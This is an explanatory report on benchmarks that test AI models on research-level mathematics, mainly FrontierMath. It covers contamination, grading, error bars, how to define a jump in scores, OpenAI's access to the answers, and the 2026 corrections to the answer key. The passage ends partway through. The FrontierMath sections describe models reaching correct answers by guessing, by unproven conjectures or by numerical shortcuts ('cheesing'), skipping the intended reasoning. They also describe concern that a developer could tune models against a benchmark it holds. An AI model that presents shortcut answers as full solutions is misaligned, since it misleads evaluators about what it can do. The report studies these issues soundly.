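# Measuring AI on New Research-Level Mathematics, and Whether Its Gains Come in Jumps

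## What is measured, and what would count as a discontinuity

A mathematics benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. For years the problems came mostly from textbooks and competitions. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now score so high on most of those that the tests no longer separate the best systems, which researchers call saturation. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four student competitions from that year, and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91.3%. The top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% on one of the four and 66.8% on another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same group has since retired all its competition tests.

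Since late 2024, several groups have tested AI models on research mathematics, using problems whose solutions are unpublished or unknown. Scores on these tests sometimes rise steeply from one model to the next. A steep rise may mean that models suddenly got better at mathematics, but it may also come from a change to the test or from a scoring rule that makes steady improvement look like a jump. Telling these apart requires knowing what the tests contain, how their answers leak, who marks them and how much scores vary by chance.

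### Contest problems and research problems

A contest problem has a known solution that a good student can find in an hour or so with standard tools. A research-level problem is the kind of question that arises in a mathematician's own work, and answering it takes specialist knowledge. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that mathematicians wrote from scratch, includes a good example. Any closed, orientable three-dimensional space fits smoothly inside a four-dimensional one built by joining enough copies of a standard piece. The problem is to find the smallest number of copies needed for one particular three-dimensional space. According to the problem's author, the answer is hard to get by combining published results, and a solver probably has to strengthen a known construction in a way that nobody has written up.

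Such questions are slow and expensive to write. Contributors to SOOHAK often spent a day or more on one hard problem, and the organisers paid up to $3,623 for a question. Research-level tests are therefore small, some with only 25 or 50 problems, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

They are also much harder for models. GPT-5 scored 72% on SOOHAK's easier collection and 26% on its hard one. Some of that drop comes from filtering, because the main route into the hard collection required every large open model on a screening panel to fail the problem first.

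Even a perfect score would show ability at only part of what mathematicians do. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out that much of modern research is working out what the question is and building a framework for answering it. Their test, like the others, starts after that work is finished.

### Three kinds of test item

Some items have a solution that the author has kept unpublished and an answer that a computer can check, such as an integer or a formula. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best-known collection of these. Others, such as those in First Proof, have an unpublished proof, and the model must write its own. Still others have no known solution. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed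 budget.

Tests with checkable answers are easy to mark, but they can only include questions that end in a number or formula. Proofs are closer to what mathematicians produce, but somebody has to read them. An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak, but nobody knows beforehand whether it is slightly or hopelessly out of reach, so a score of zero is hard to interpret.

Dekoninck and colleagues' MathArena platform falls near the edge of these categories. It takes questions from papers that have just appeared, makes a new edition roughly every month and drops each edition after three months. Of the 57 final-answer questions in its August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that settled an open problem.

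### How answers leak

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a problem, its solution or a close relative, or can look one of them up. In the simplest case, the training data contain the exact problem. Balunovic and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school contest. They used the distribution of human scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than expected after this adjustment, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher.

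A new problem can closely resemble an older one. The same researchers found that 8 problems from AIME 2025 had already appeared online in similar form, though most were easy and the overall results barely depended on them. Earlier versions are harder to rule out in research mathematics, because a lemma may appear in a forgotten paper under different terminology. A model that finds it has done something useful, but it has searched the literature rather than solved the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues discarded any candidate question for which an AI system found an earlier answer that they had not known about.

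Models can also find answers by searching the web during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined search-equipped systems on six medical question sets. On one old and widely copied set, the system studied most closely came across a page containing both question and answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. The paper estimates that such contamination inflated overall scores by up to 4%. That figure doesn't carry over directly to research mathematics, because lemmas from draft papers aren't copied across the web the way exam questions are. MathArena deals with the risk by giving models Python and computer algebra but no internet connection, while First Proof allowed unrestricted search on the grounds that its answers had never been online.

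A model's developer may also have access to the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to trust that it did not. Running a test also exposes the questions slightly, because they are sent to the company's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues switched off data sharing while they tested their questions, and noted that Google would still keep the text for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

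Leakage can look like a jump in ability because it tends to arrive with a new model. If a test becomes public in March and a model's training data runs to June, that model can beat its predecessor without being any better at mathematics. MathArena checks for this by comparing a model's scores on editions from before and after the model's release, and Dekoninck and colleagues report that the two sets of scores almost always agree closely.

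### Three ways of marking

Final-answer grading compares the model's answer with a stored one. This comparison is now nearly a solved problem. MathArena uses a language model to decide whether two expressions are equal, and its verdicts matched the true labels on 99.65% of past responses. The weakness is that a model can get the right answer without a correct argument. If the smallest number of copies in the SOOHAK question is low, a model that tries small numbers may find it without using any topology. In MathArena's August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Presumably some of its right answers were guesses too, and those earned full marks.

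Proof grading assesses whether a written argument is correct and complete. First Proof relies on human experts because one question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples, and no stored text covers them all. Proof scores can be very different from final-answer scores. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on the final-answer contests but earned only 38% of the points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where two graders independently marked each anonymised solution. Some of this difference is due to the Olympiad problems being harder.

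Even the 38% depended on a harness, which is software that calls a model many times, divides the work and checks the output. For each problem, the harness collected 32 attempts and had the model pick the best in a knockout tournament. One grader who looked through the raw attempts estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer, rather than a referee, can check step by step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. The check catches missing steps, including any skipped with Lean's placeholder command, "sorry". According to the Lean reference manual, the check is meaningful only if the formal statement expresses what the mathematician intended and nobody has added an unsound axiom. Course notes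 from MIT use the term "specification risk" for the danger that the formal statement doesn't match the intended one, and make the human responsible for it.

Submitted code could also tamper with how Lean reads the statement. To prevent this, MathArena uses a tool called Comparator, which replays the finished proof in the kernel, out of reach of the submitted code, and confirms that it proves the theorem that was set. A person therefore still has to read the statement, but not the proof.

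Lean scores also reflect how well a model writes Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% on MathArena's final-answer questions for September 2026 and 35.8% on its Lean problems from the same month. The problems differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of having to write Lean, but it is too wide to treat the two scores as interchangeable.

### How far a score moves by luck

Suppose the questions on a test are a random draw from a huge pool of similar questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate how different. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

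SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a range of 1.96 standard errors either side gives the usual 95% interval.

| Score | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 14 points | 42% to 98% |
| 88% | 41 | 5 points | 78% to 98% |
| 87% | 285 | 2 points | 83% to 91% |

For the difference between two models, the squared standard errors add: SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²). If an older model solves 5 of 10 problems and a newer one solves 7, the gain is 20 points with a standard error of 21, a ratio of about 0.9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that chance alone produces a ratio above 1, in either direction, 32% of the time. On a test of 285 questions, the same 20-point gain would be five standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

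When both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which gives a sharper comparison because models tend to find the same questions hard. Ten questions are still too few. Even if the newer model solved everything the older one did plus two more, its 20-point gain would have a standard error of about 13 points, a ratio of 1.5, which is short of the conventional 1.96.

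The simple formula understates the uncertainty in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. At a score of 0% or 100%, the formula gives an error of zero, even though a small test can't establish the true rate exactly. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older correction for small samples. A model that solves none of ten problems could still have a true success rate of up to 28% by Wilson's method. This matters for research-level tests, where early models often score zero and the first success looks like a breakthrough.

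Repeated attempts can also make the margin of error look too small. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times per question and treated every answer as a separate trial, which gave GPT-5 a margin of error of 2.4 points either way. Miller warns against this because four answers to the same question are not independent. Counting each of the 130 questions once would give 4.9 points, and the right figure lies somewhere between the two. None of these formulas accounts for leaked answers or mistakes in the answer key.

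### Defining and sizing a jump

The most developed definition of a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden advances to judge how likely they are in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantively revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from extrapolation. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a discontinuity in years, dividing the latest gain by the earlier annual rate of progress and subtracting the years that actually passed. In its worked example, a measure that has been rising by 2 a year stands at 600, then reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

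AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it equaled at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equaled at least 100. It called one robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. Across 38 trends it found 88 substantial discontinuities, only 14 of them both large and robust. Even these counts overstate how common discontinuities are, because the group looked for trends likely to contain them. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 showed no substantial discontinuity.

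How far ahead of the trend something is depends on the curve one extrapolates. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola.

The thresholds don't transfer well to percentage scores. On MathArena's current tests, the best model of May 2025 has an estimated score of 17.6%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 80.6% in the autumn of 2026. That is more than 40 points a year, so a ten-year discontinuity on top of that trend would need over 400 points on a scale that stops at 100. For AI mathematics, it makes more sense to measure discontinuities in months or to use a scale without a ceiling. Scores that start at zero cause the opposite problem, because after a period of no progress, any gain equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress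 around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately.

A jump in the strict sense is a level shift, a one-off rise above the earlier trend line after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. Suppose successive models score 20, 30, 40 and then 65 on a test. If the next model scores 75, the level has shifted, and if it scores 90, the slope has changed. Nobody can tell which it is from the 65 alone, and AI Impacts generally assumes a new, faster trend only after two discontinuities in a row. Both can also happen at once. In 1987 a new superconductor put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. For AI models, the earlier rate has to come from short, noisy trend lines fitted across model generations.

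A change in the test can produce an apparent jump. In August 2026 MathArena began choosing harder questions, let models work through their coding harnesses and replaced its answer-checking program with a language model. Its maintainers found that the choice of harness made little difference, but scores from before and after that month still come from different tests. The remedy is to rerun the older models under the new conditions. If their scores also rise, the changes to the test account for at least part of the jump.

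### Why forecasters care

AI Impacts studied discontinuities because a jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would affect people trying to prepare for it. Advanced AI that arrived through a large discontinuity would arguably come sooner than predicted, shift more power and be more dangerous. It might also give one party a decisive advantage. Researchers would focus more on how to prepare or get any warning at all, and less on when present trends will reach human level. Steep but continuous progress could also leave people little time to react, though a forecaster watching the trend would have seen it coming.

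The group thought that large jumps are rare in technology generally, and it had seen no convincing argument that AI was an exception. It said that a substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress would shift its view, if it occurred on a measure that people had already been working hard to improve. Research-level mathematics is now such a measure, since several companies are competing for the top scores.

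## FrontierMath: unpublished problems with checkable answers

The first big apparent jump on research-level problems came on FrontierMath. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) presented Epoch AI's benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024, and none of the six leading models they tested solved more than 2% of it. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25%. Much of that gap came from how OpenAI ran the test, and some later records may also partly reflect how the tests were run.

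### How Epoch AI built it

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers, and Fields Medalists. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check: an exact integer, a matrix, or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Guessing without doing the mathematics also had to have less than a 1% chance of success, so the answers are large numbers or complicated objects.

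Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and guessability. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. That estimate was far too low, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

The original dataset has 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level and makes up 20% of the 300, Tier 2 is graduate level (40%) and Tier 3 is research level (40%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* instead describes Tier 3 as suitable for an advanced graduate student and calls only Tier 4 "research-level". On either description, most of the 300 are easier than research problems, so a "FrontierMath score" reported without its tier may not reflect performance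 on research-level mathematics.

By April 2025 Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had found that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing questions. He then moved on to Tier 4, a set of problems that would challenge even an academic mathematician, according to Scientific American. Epoch published ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4 as samples, and it bases its scores on the remaining 290 lower-tier and 48 Tier 4 problems.

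Epoch AI also gave 23 of the problems to around forty strong undergraduates and specialists, who worked in eight teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams between them solved 35%. o4-mini solved 22%, taking 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch chose problems to suit the participants' backgrounds, which favoured the humans, but no team had a specialist in every field.

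### A sample problem

One of the samples released at launch concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture. When the powers of 2 are divided by 5, the remainders are 2, 4, 3, 1 and then repeat. This cycle includes every nonzero remainder, so 2 is called a primitive root modulo 5. Dividing by 7 gives the cycle 2, 4, 1, which misses 3, 5 and 6. The length of the cycle (4 in the first case, 3 in the second) is the order of 2 modulo that prime. Artin's conjecture predicts how often, across primes, the cycle is as long as possible.

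A short program can estimate this by counting. Below 100, 2 is a primitive root for 12 of the 25 primes, or 48%, and the share drifts slowly downward as the count continues. A heuristic argument gets much further. The cycle falls short if, for some prime q, p − 1 is divisible by q and 2 is a q-th power modulo p. The first condition holds for 1 in q − 1 primes p, and the second for 1 in q of those. If the conditions for different q are independent, the share of primes for which 2 is a primitive root is

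(1 − 1/(2·1)) × (1 − 1/(3·2)) × (1 − 1/(5·4)) × (1 − 1/(7·6)) × … ≈ 0.37396

A computer can calculate this product to any number of digits. The hard part is proving that the independence assumption leads to the right value, and checking only the digits doesn't show whether the solver has proved this.

The FrontierMath problem builds a more elaborate quantity from a truncated version of the order. Its first published version contained a formula that made no sense. A former Olympiad silver medallist noticed the mistake in about five minutes and described it in the March 2025 essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since launch. The problem's author accepted the correction but replied that some models had presumably worked out what the problem meant, because they had reached approximately right answers, although exact matching gives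 no credit for these.

### A test run, step by step

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reproduces the prompt that starts a run. The model receives one problem, the type of answer required and a budget of 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Both input and output count towards it.

The model can reason at length and run Python code, with libraries for number theory, algebra and networks. Each piece of code can run for up to 30 seconds and returns only what it prints. Nothing carries over between pieces, so the model must redefine its variables each time. The prompt includes advice to start with a plan, summarise findings now and then, and check the answer before submitting.

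If the model reaches 660,000 tokens without submitting an answer, it has to submit one in its next message. If it reaches the one-million-token limit before submitting, the run ends and it scores zero. To submit, it writes a Python function called "answer" that takes no input and returns the result. This lets the model submit an enormous integer without typing out the digits. A correct result earns one point, and anything else earns none.

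Epoch raised the budget tenfold in November 2025. Newer models had kept running out under the old one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 with the old budget and 29% with the new one. GPT-5 had exceeded the old budget on 3% of problems. Those problems can account for at most three of the four points gained, so some of the gain was presumably luck.

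Technical failures also lowered scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, but 3 of its 48 problems counted as wrong only because requests to Google's servers kept failing. Similarly, 8 of Grok 4's 48 problems counted as wrong because of similar errors.

### Right answers without the argument

Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 transcripts of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen ended in a correct answer. In most of those, the model solved the problem as intended, but in a substantial minority it skipped some of the reasoning that the problem was supposed to require. In one case it formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right number without trying to prove it, which Epoch calls "cheesing".

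Stronger models also take shortcuts. Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems, judged the solutions by OpenAI's models valid but noticed that both relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Shortcuts can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that another problem author thinks models fail on his problem because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to try to prove that assumption, and he found that the truth was more subtle.

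Some shortcuts come from existing papers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that removed much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The solution counts as fair because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may look up papers.

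All-or-nothing marking also hides near misses. About 18% of o3-mini's wrong transcripts were very close to a correct solution. In one, the model only had to add up values that it could already compute.

In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the Olympiad medallist mainly complains that problems with numerical answers test a different skill from proving theorems. OpenAI had reported 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini. Yet as far as the writer knew, the model couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem, and on Hungarian school contests it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. OpenAI's figure for Tier 3 alone was 28%, almost as high as for the whole set. The writer suspected that the solved problems were those that needed few ideas, whatever their official level.

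The evidence for that is mixed. The writer used an ordinary chat window, and later added that OpenAI's runs had involved drastically longer reasoning, which the model often used to catch its own mistakes. In Epoch's tests, a version of o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3, which is what we would expect if the tiers measure difficulty. But the contributor who wrote the Artin problem, and who had treated guessability as a critical constraint, agreed that some problems are much easier to guess than others. He noted that another contributor, Daniel Litt, hadn't fully taken in the requirement. Two models with the same score may therefore have done different amounts of mathematics.

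### Who held the answers

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, the public didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement on 20 December. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

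In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, publicized OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and kept the problems out of email and online editors to prevent leaks. Many of them did not know that the client was an AI company.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu also said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI hadn't seen. The claim about the holdout set was premature, because Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it, and OpenAI was going to receive the problem statements anyway.

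The verbal agreement didn't satisfy many readers. One contributor pointed out that even a written one would be hard to check. Others were more worried about how a company could use a good test without training on it than about training on the answers. The company could run the test on many small experimental models and keep whatever changes raised the score. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, as saying that OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look closer to AGI than it was. Glazer personally believed the 25% was legitimate, but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

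### What happened to o3's 25%

Epoch published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model to the public. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, gives the score as about 10%.

The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had used a pre-release version of the model and a lot of computation per problem. In December its research chief, Mark Chen, had credited the score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", Candid.Technology reports. OpenAI's result may come from the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of the problem set, while Epoch used 290 from the February 2025 version.

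The new problems can't explain most of the drop unless they were much harder within each tier. Tier 3 grew from 25% of the set to 40%, while the other two tiers shrank in proportion. If o3 solved the same share of each tier both times, this change would have lowered its score by at most five points, from 25% to 20%, even if it solved no Tier 3 problems. At least ten of the fifteen points would then have come from the model version, the computing budget or the harness. OpenAI's access to the answers is a poor explanation for the drop, because it also had most of the answers to the later set.

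o3-mini shows the same pattern, with 32% in OpenAI's run and 11% in Epoch's. So the leap from 2% to 25% in six weeks compared ordinary runs of older models with a very expensive run of a new one. In Epoch's own tests the scores went from under 2% in November 2024 to 11% for o3-mini by March and 15–19% for o4-mini in April. That is still fast, but it took five months and several models.

### Did access help?

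If OpenAI's access to the answers had helped its models, they should do worse on problems whose answers Epoch withheld. By early 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20.

| Model and tier | Solutions OpenAI holds | Solutions Epoch holds back |
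|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received, which is the opposite of what leakage would cause. The most likely reason is that those 20 problems are easier. None of these comparisons corrects for difficulty. An obvious check would be whether Google's and Anthropic's models show the same gap, since their developers have neither set.

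The Tiers 1–3 result is weak evidence of leakage. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. With only 53 held-back solutions, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true difference could be anything from 25 points in the same direction to 5 points in the opposite one. GPT-5.4 Pro was not mostly reciting answers, since it solved 42% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, but leakage may still have raised its score by a few points.

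### The scores in order

The next table lists the main results on the original version. The figures for GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and those for GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| December 2024 | o3, OpenAI's run | over 25% | – | Meyer |
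| April 2025 | o3, Epoch's run | about 10% | – | Crouse |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | – | Crouse |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, larger budget | 29% | – | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 40% | 15% | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
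| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 40% | OpenAI |

Excluding OpenAI's o3 run, the best score on Tiers 1–3 rose by about three points a month between April 2025 and April 2026, and no single model stands out.

The Tier 4 results look more like a jump. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, compared with the previous record of 9 by Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI called this "a substantial jump". The difference is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so chance could account for a good part of it. The test conditions also differed. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out, whereas it tested Gemini 3 Pro with that software and excluded three problems lost to server failures. Using the website probably didn't matter much, since GPT-5 Pro solved six problems with each method, though not the same six.

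Computation probably mattered more. "Pro" is OpenAI's label for settings that use a lot of computation per question. The ordinary GPT-5.2, from the same generation, scored 15%, and its various settings gained only one or two more solved problems when two faulty problems were corrected in January 2026. Much of the apparent jump between generations is therefore a difference between two settings of the same generation.

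### How much was within reach

A model may solve some problems in repeated runs that it misses in a single run. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 in 32 runs to find out how many. The share of problems solved at least once was 29% after one run, 35% after two, 39% after four, 43% after eight, 45% after sixteen and 46% after all 32.

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before, so Epoch estimated that the total would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems the model had never solved, and the model solved none of them. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 can't solve them. Epoch gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is then 1 in 1,024, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least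 once.

Epoch then pooled all its runs, including those of other companies' models. Across these runs, 165 of the 290 problems (57%) were solved at least once. Most models solved largely the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other model had solved. But ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system did.

To estimate the ceiling, Epoch added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and another 6 for everything else, which gave 70%. It added these gains as if they didn't overlap, so the true figure was probably lower. Allowing for errors in up to 10% of problems, Epoch concluded that about 20% were out of reach for the models of the day. Epoch found many faulty problems in 2026, so the models probably failed on some of that 20% because the problem or its stored answer was wrong.

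Epoch had also projected that a model would score 70% in a single run during the first half of 2026, and thought the 57% made this believable. The best score on the original version by late April was 52%. Epoch replaced that version with a corrected one in June, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Anthropic's model on the corrected Tiers 1–3. Scores were behind the projection when the test changed, and a score on the corrected problems can't settle whether a model would have reached 70% on the original ones in time.

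The October analysis also offered a way to tell improved reliability from new ability, which is to check whether a better score comes from problems that some model had already solved. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52% on Tiers 1–3 is about 152 problems, fewer than the 165 already solved at least once by October 2025. The whole rise from 29% to 52% could therefore come from models more consistently solving problems that were already within reach. On Tier 4, however, models had solved 13 problems between them before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, so perfect consistency on those would have given 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before. After GPT-5.4's runs, the number of Tier 4 problems ever solved was 20, up from 9 in October, although some of that increase comes from running more attempts.

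## The 2026 correction of FrontierMath and its effect on scores

In spring 2026, Epoch AI used AI models to look for mistakes in FrontierMath, and they found far more of them than human reviewers had. On 11 May it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. On 12 June it released a corrected version, v2. Scores rose steeply, even for models that hadn't changed.

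### What Epoch AI changed

The changelog that Epoch AI published with v2 gives the number of problems corrected and removed.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share affected | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Private problems used for scores | 285 | 41 | 326 |

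The 147 affected problems are 42% of the original 350, up from the third announced in May, so Epoch must have found more errors after that announcement. Tier 4 problems were harder to repair. Epoch dropped 7 of the 19 faulty ones, compared with 5 of 128 in the lower tiers.

The 2024 estimate of 1 error in 20 came from a second review of 35 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Two out of 35 is 6%, so the published estimate seems to have counted only the wrong answers. Including the problems with missing assumptions would have raised it to 23%, if no problem had both faults. Part of the gap between 5% and 42% may therefore come from different definitions of an error. But the reviewers must also have missed many faulty problems, because at a rate of 42% a sample of 35 should contain about 15.

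Reviewers probably missed the errors because checking a problem properly can take as long as solving it, which means days for the harder ones. Reading the author's solution to see whether each step looks plausible is much quicker, but it can miss a sign error. A model can solve the problem from scratch several times and compare the results with the stored answer.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) presents the 42% as routine, on the grounds that Epoch called the original error rate comparable to that of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled images. But Besiroglu and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, about the 1-in-20 estimate.

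### Kinds of error

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Because marking is all-or-nothing, a small error in the stored answer means a correct solution gets no credit. According to abvx's commentary *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, many of the errors were lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. The commentary gives no counts or sources, so the mix of errors is uncertain.

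Two faults that Epoch fixed in January 2026 are better documented. Both were in Tier 4 and came to light while Epoch was testing GPT-5.2 Pro. The first was a grading program that rejected correct answers. When Epoch regraded the old runs, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of the ordinary GPT-5.2 each gained a point. The second was an error in a problem statement, which made the old answers useless. Epoch corrected the statement and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

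At the same time, Epoch corrected one of its public sample problems. Several models had been giving 281718171540, which was the right answer to the question as printed, but the stored answer was for the question the author had meant to ask.

These faults affect a model's score differently. If the stored answer is wrong, a correct solution always scores zero, because the model would have to repeat the author's mistake to match it. A model has a slightly better chance on a misstated problem, since it may guess what the author meant and answer that instead.

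### How a wrong answer key caps a score

Suppose a share e of the problems have faults that cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, and a model can solve a share s of the sound ones. If it gets no credit on the faulty problems, its score is

score = (1 − e) × s

The highest possible score is then 1 − e. In Tier 4, the scored set shrank from 48 problems to 41, so all seven removed problems were scored ones. Up to two of the 12 corrected problems may have been the public samples, which don't count towards scores. That leaves 29 to 31 sound problems among the original 48, so a flawless solver would have scored 60% to 65%. In Tiers 1–3, the same calculation gives 162 to 172 sound problems out of 290, or 56% to 59%.

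Faulty problems make every gain look smaller than it is. With e at 38%, a model that goes from solving 50% of the sound problems to solving 80% moves from 31% to 50% on the test. Scores level off as models approach the cap, which makes the remaining problems look too hard for them. Scores from repeated attempts level off in the same way, because extra runs can get credit for the last few sound problems but none of the faulty ones.

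This changes how to interpret Epoch's October 2025 study of how many problems models could solve. By then, models had solved 165 problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, almost exactly the number of sound problems. A few of the 165 were probably faulty problems that a model got credit for anyway, so models may not have solved quite every sound problem. But the limit Epoch measured was largely due to errors in its own answer key. Epoch had allowed for errors in up to 10% of problems, about a quarter of the true figure. Faulty answers would also explain why GPT-5 made no progress in 100 further runs on each of ten unsolved problems.

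Tier 4 looks similar. According to Epoch AI, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once by March 2026, and ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved no more than one run of GPT-5.4 Pro. That is 42% of the tier, which suggests that most of it was still out of reach, but the share rises to two thirds if only about 30 problems are counted.

### The same model before and after

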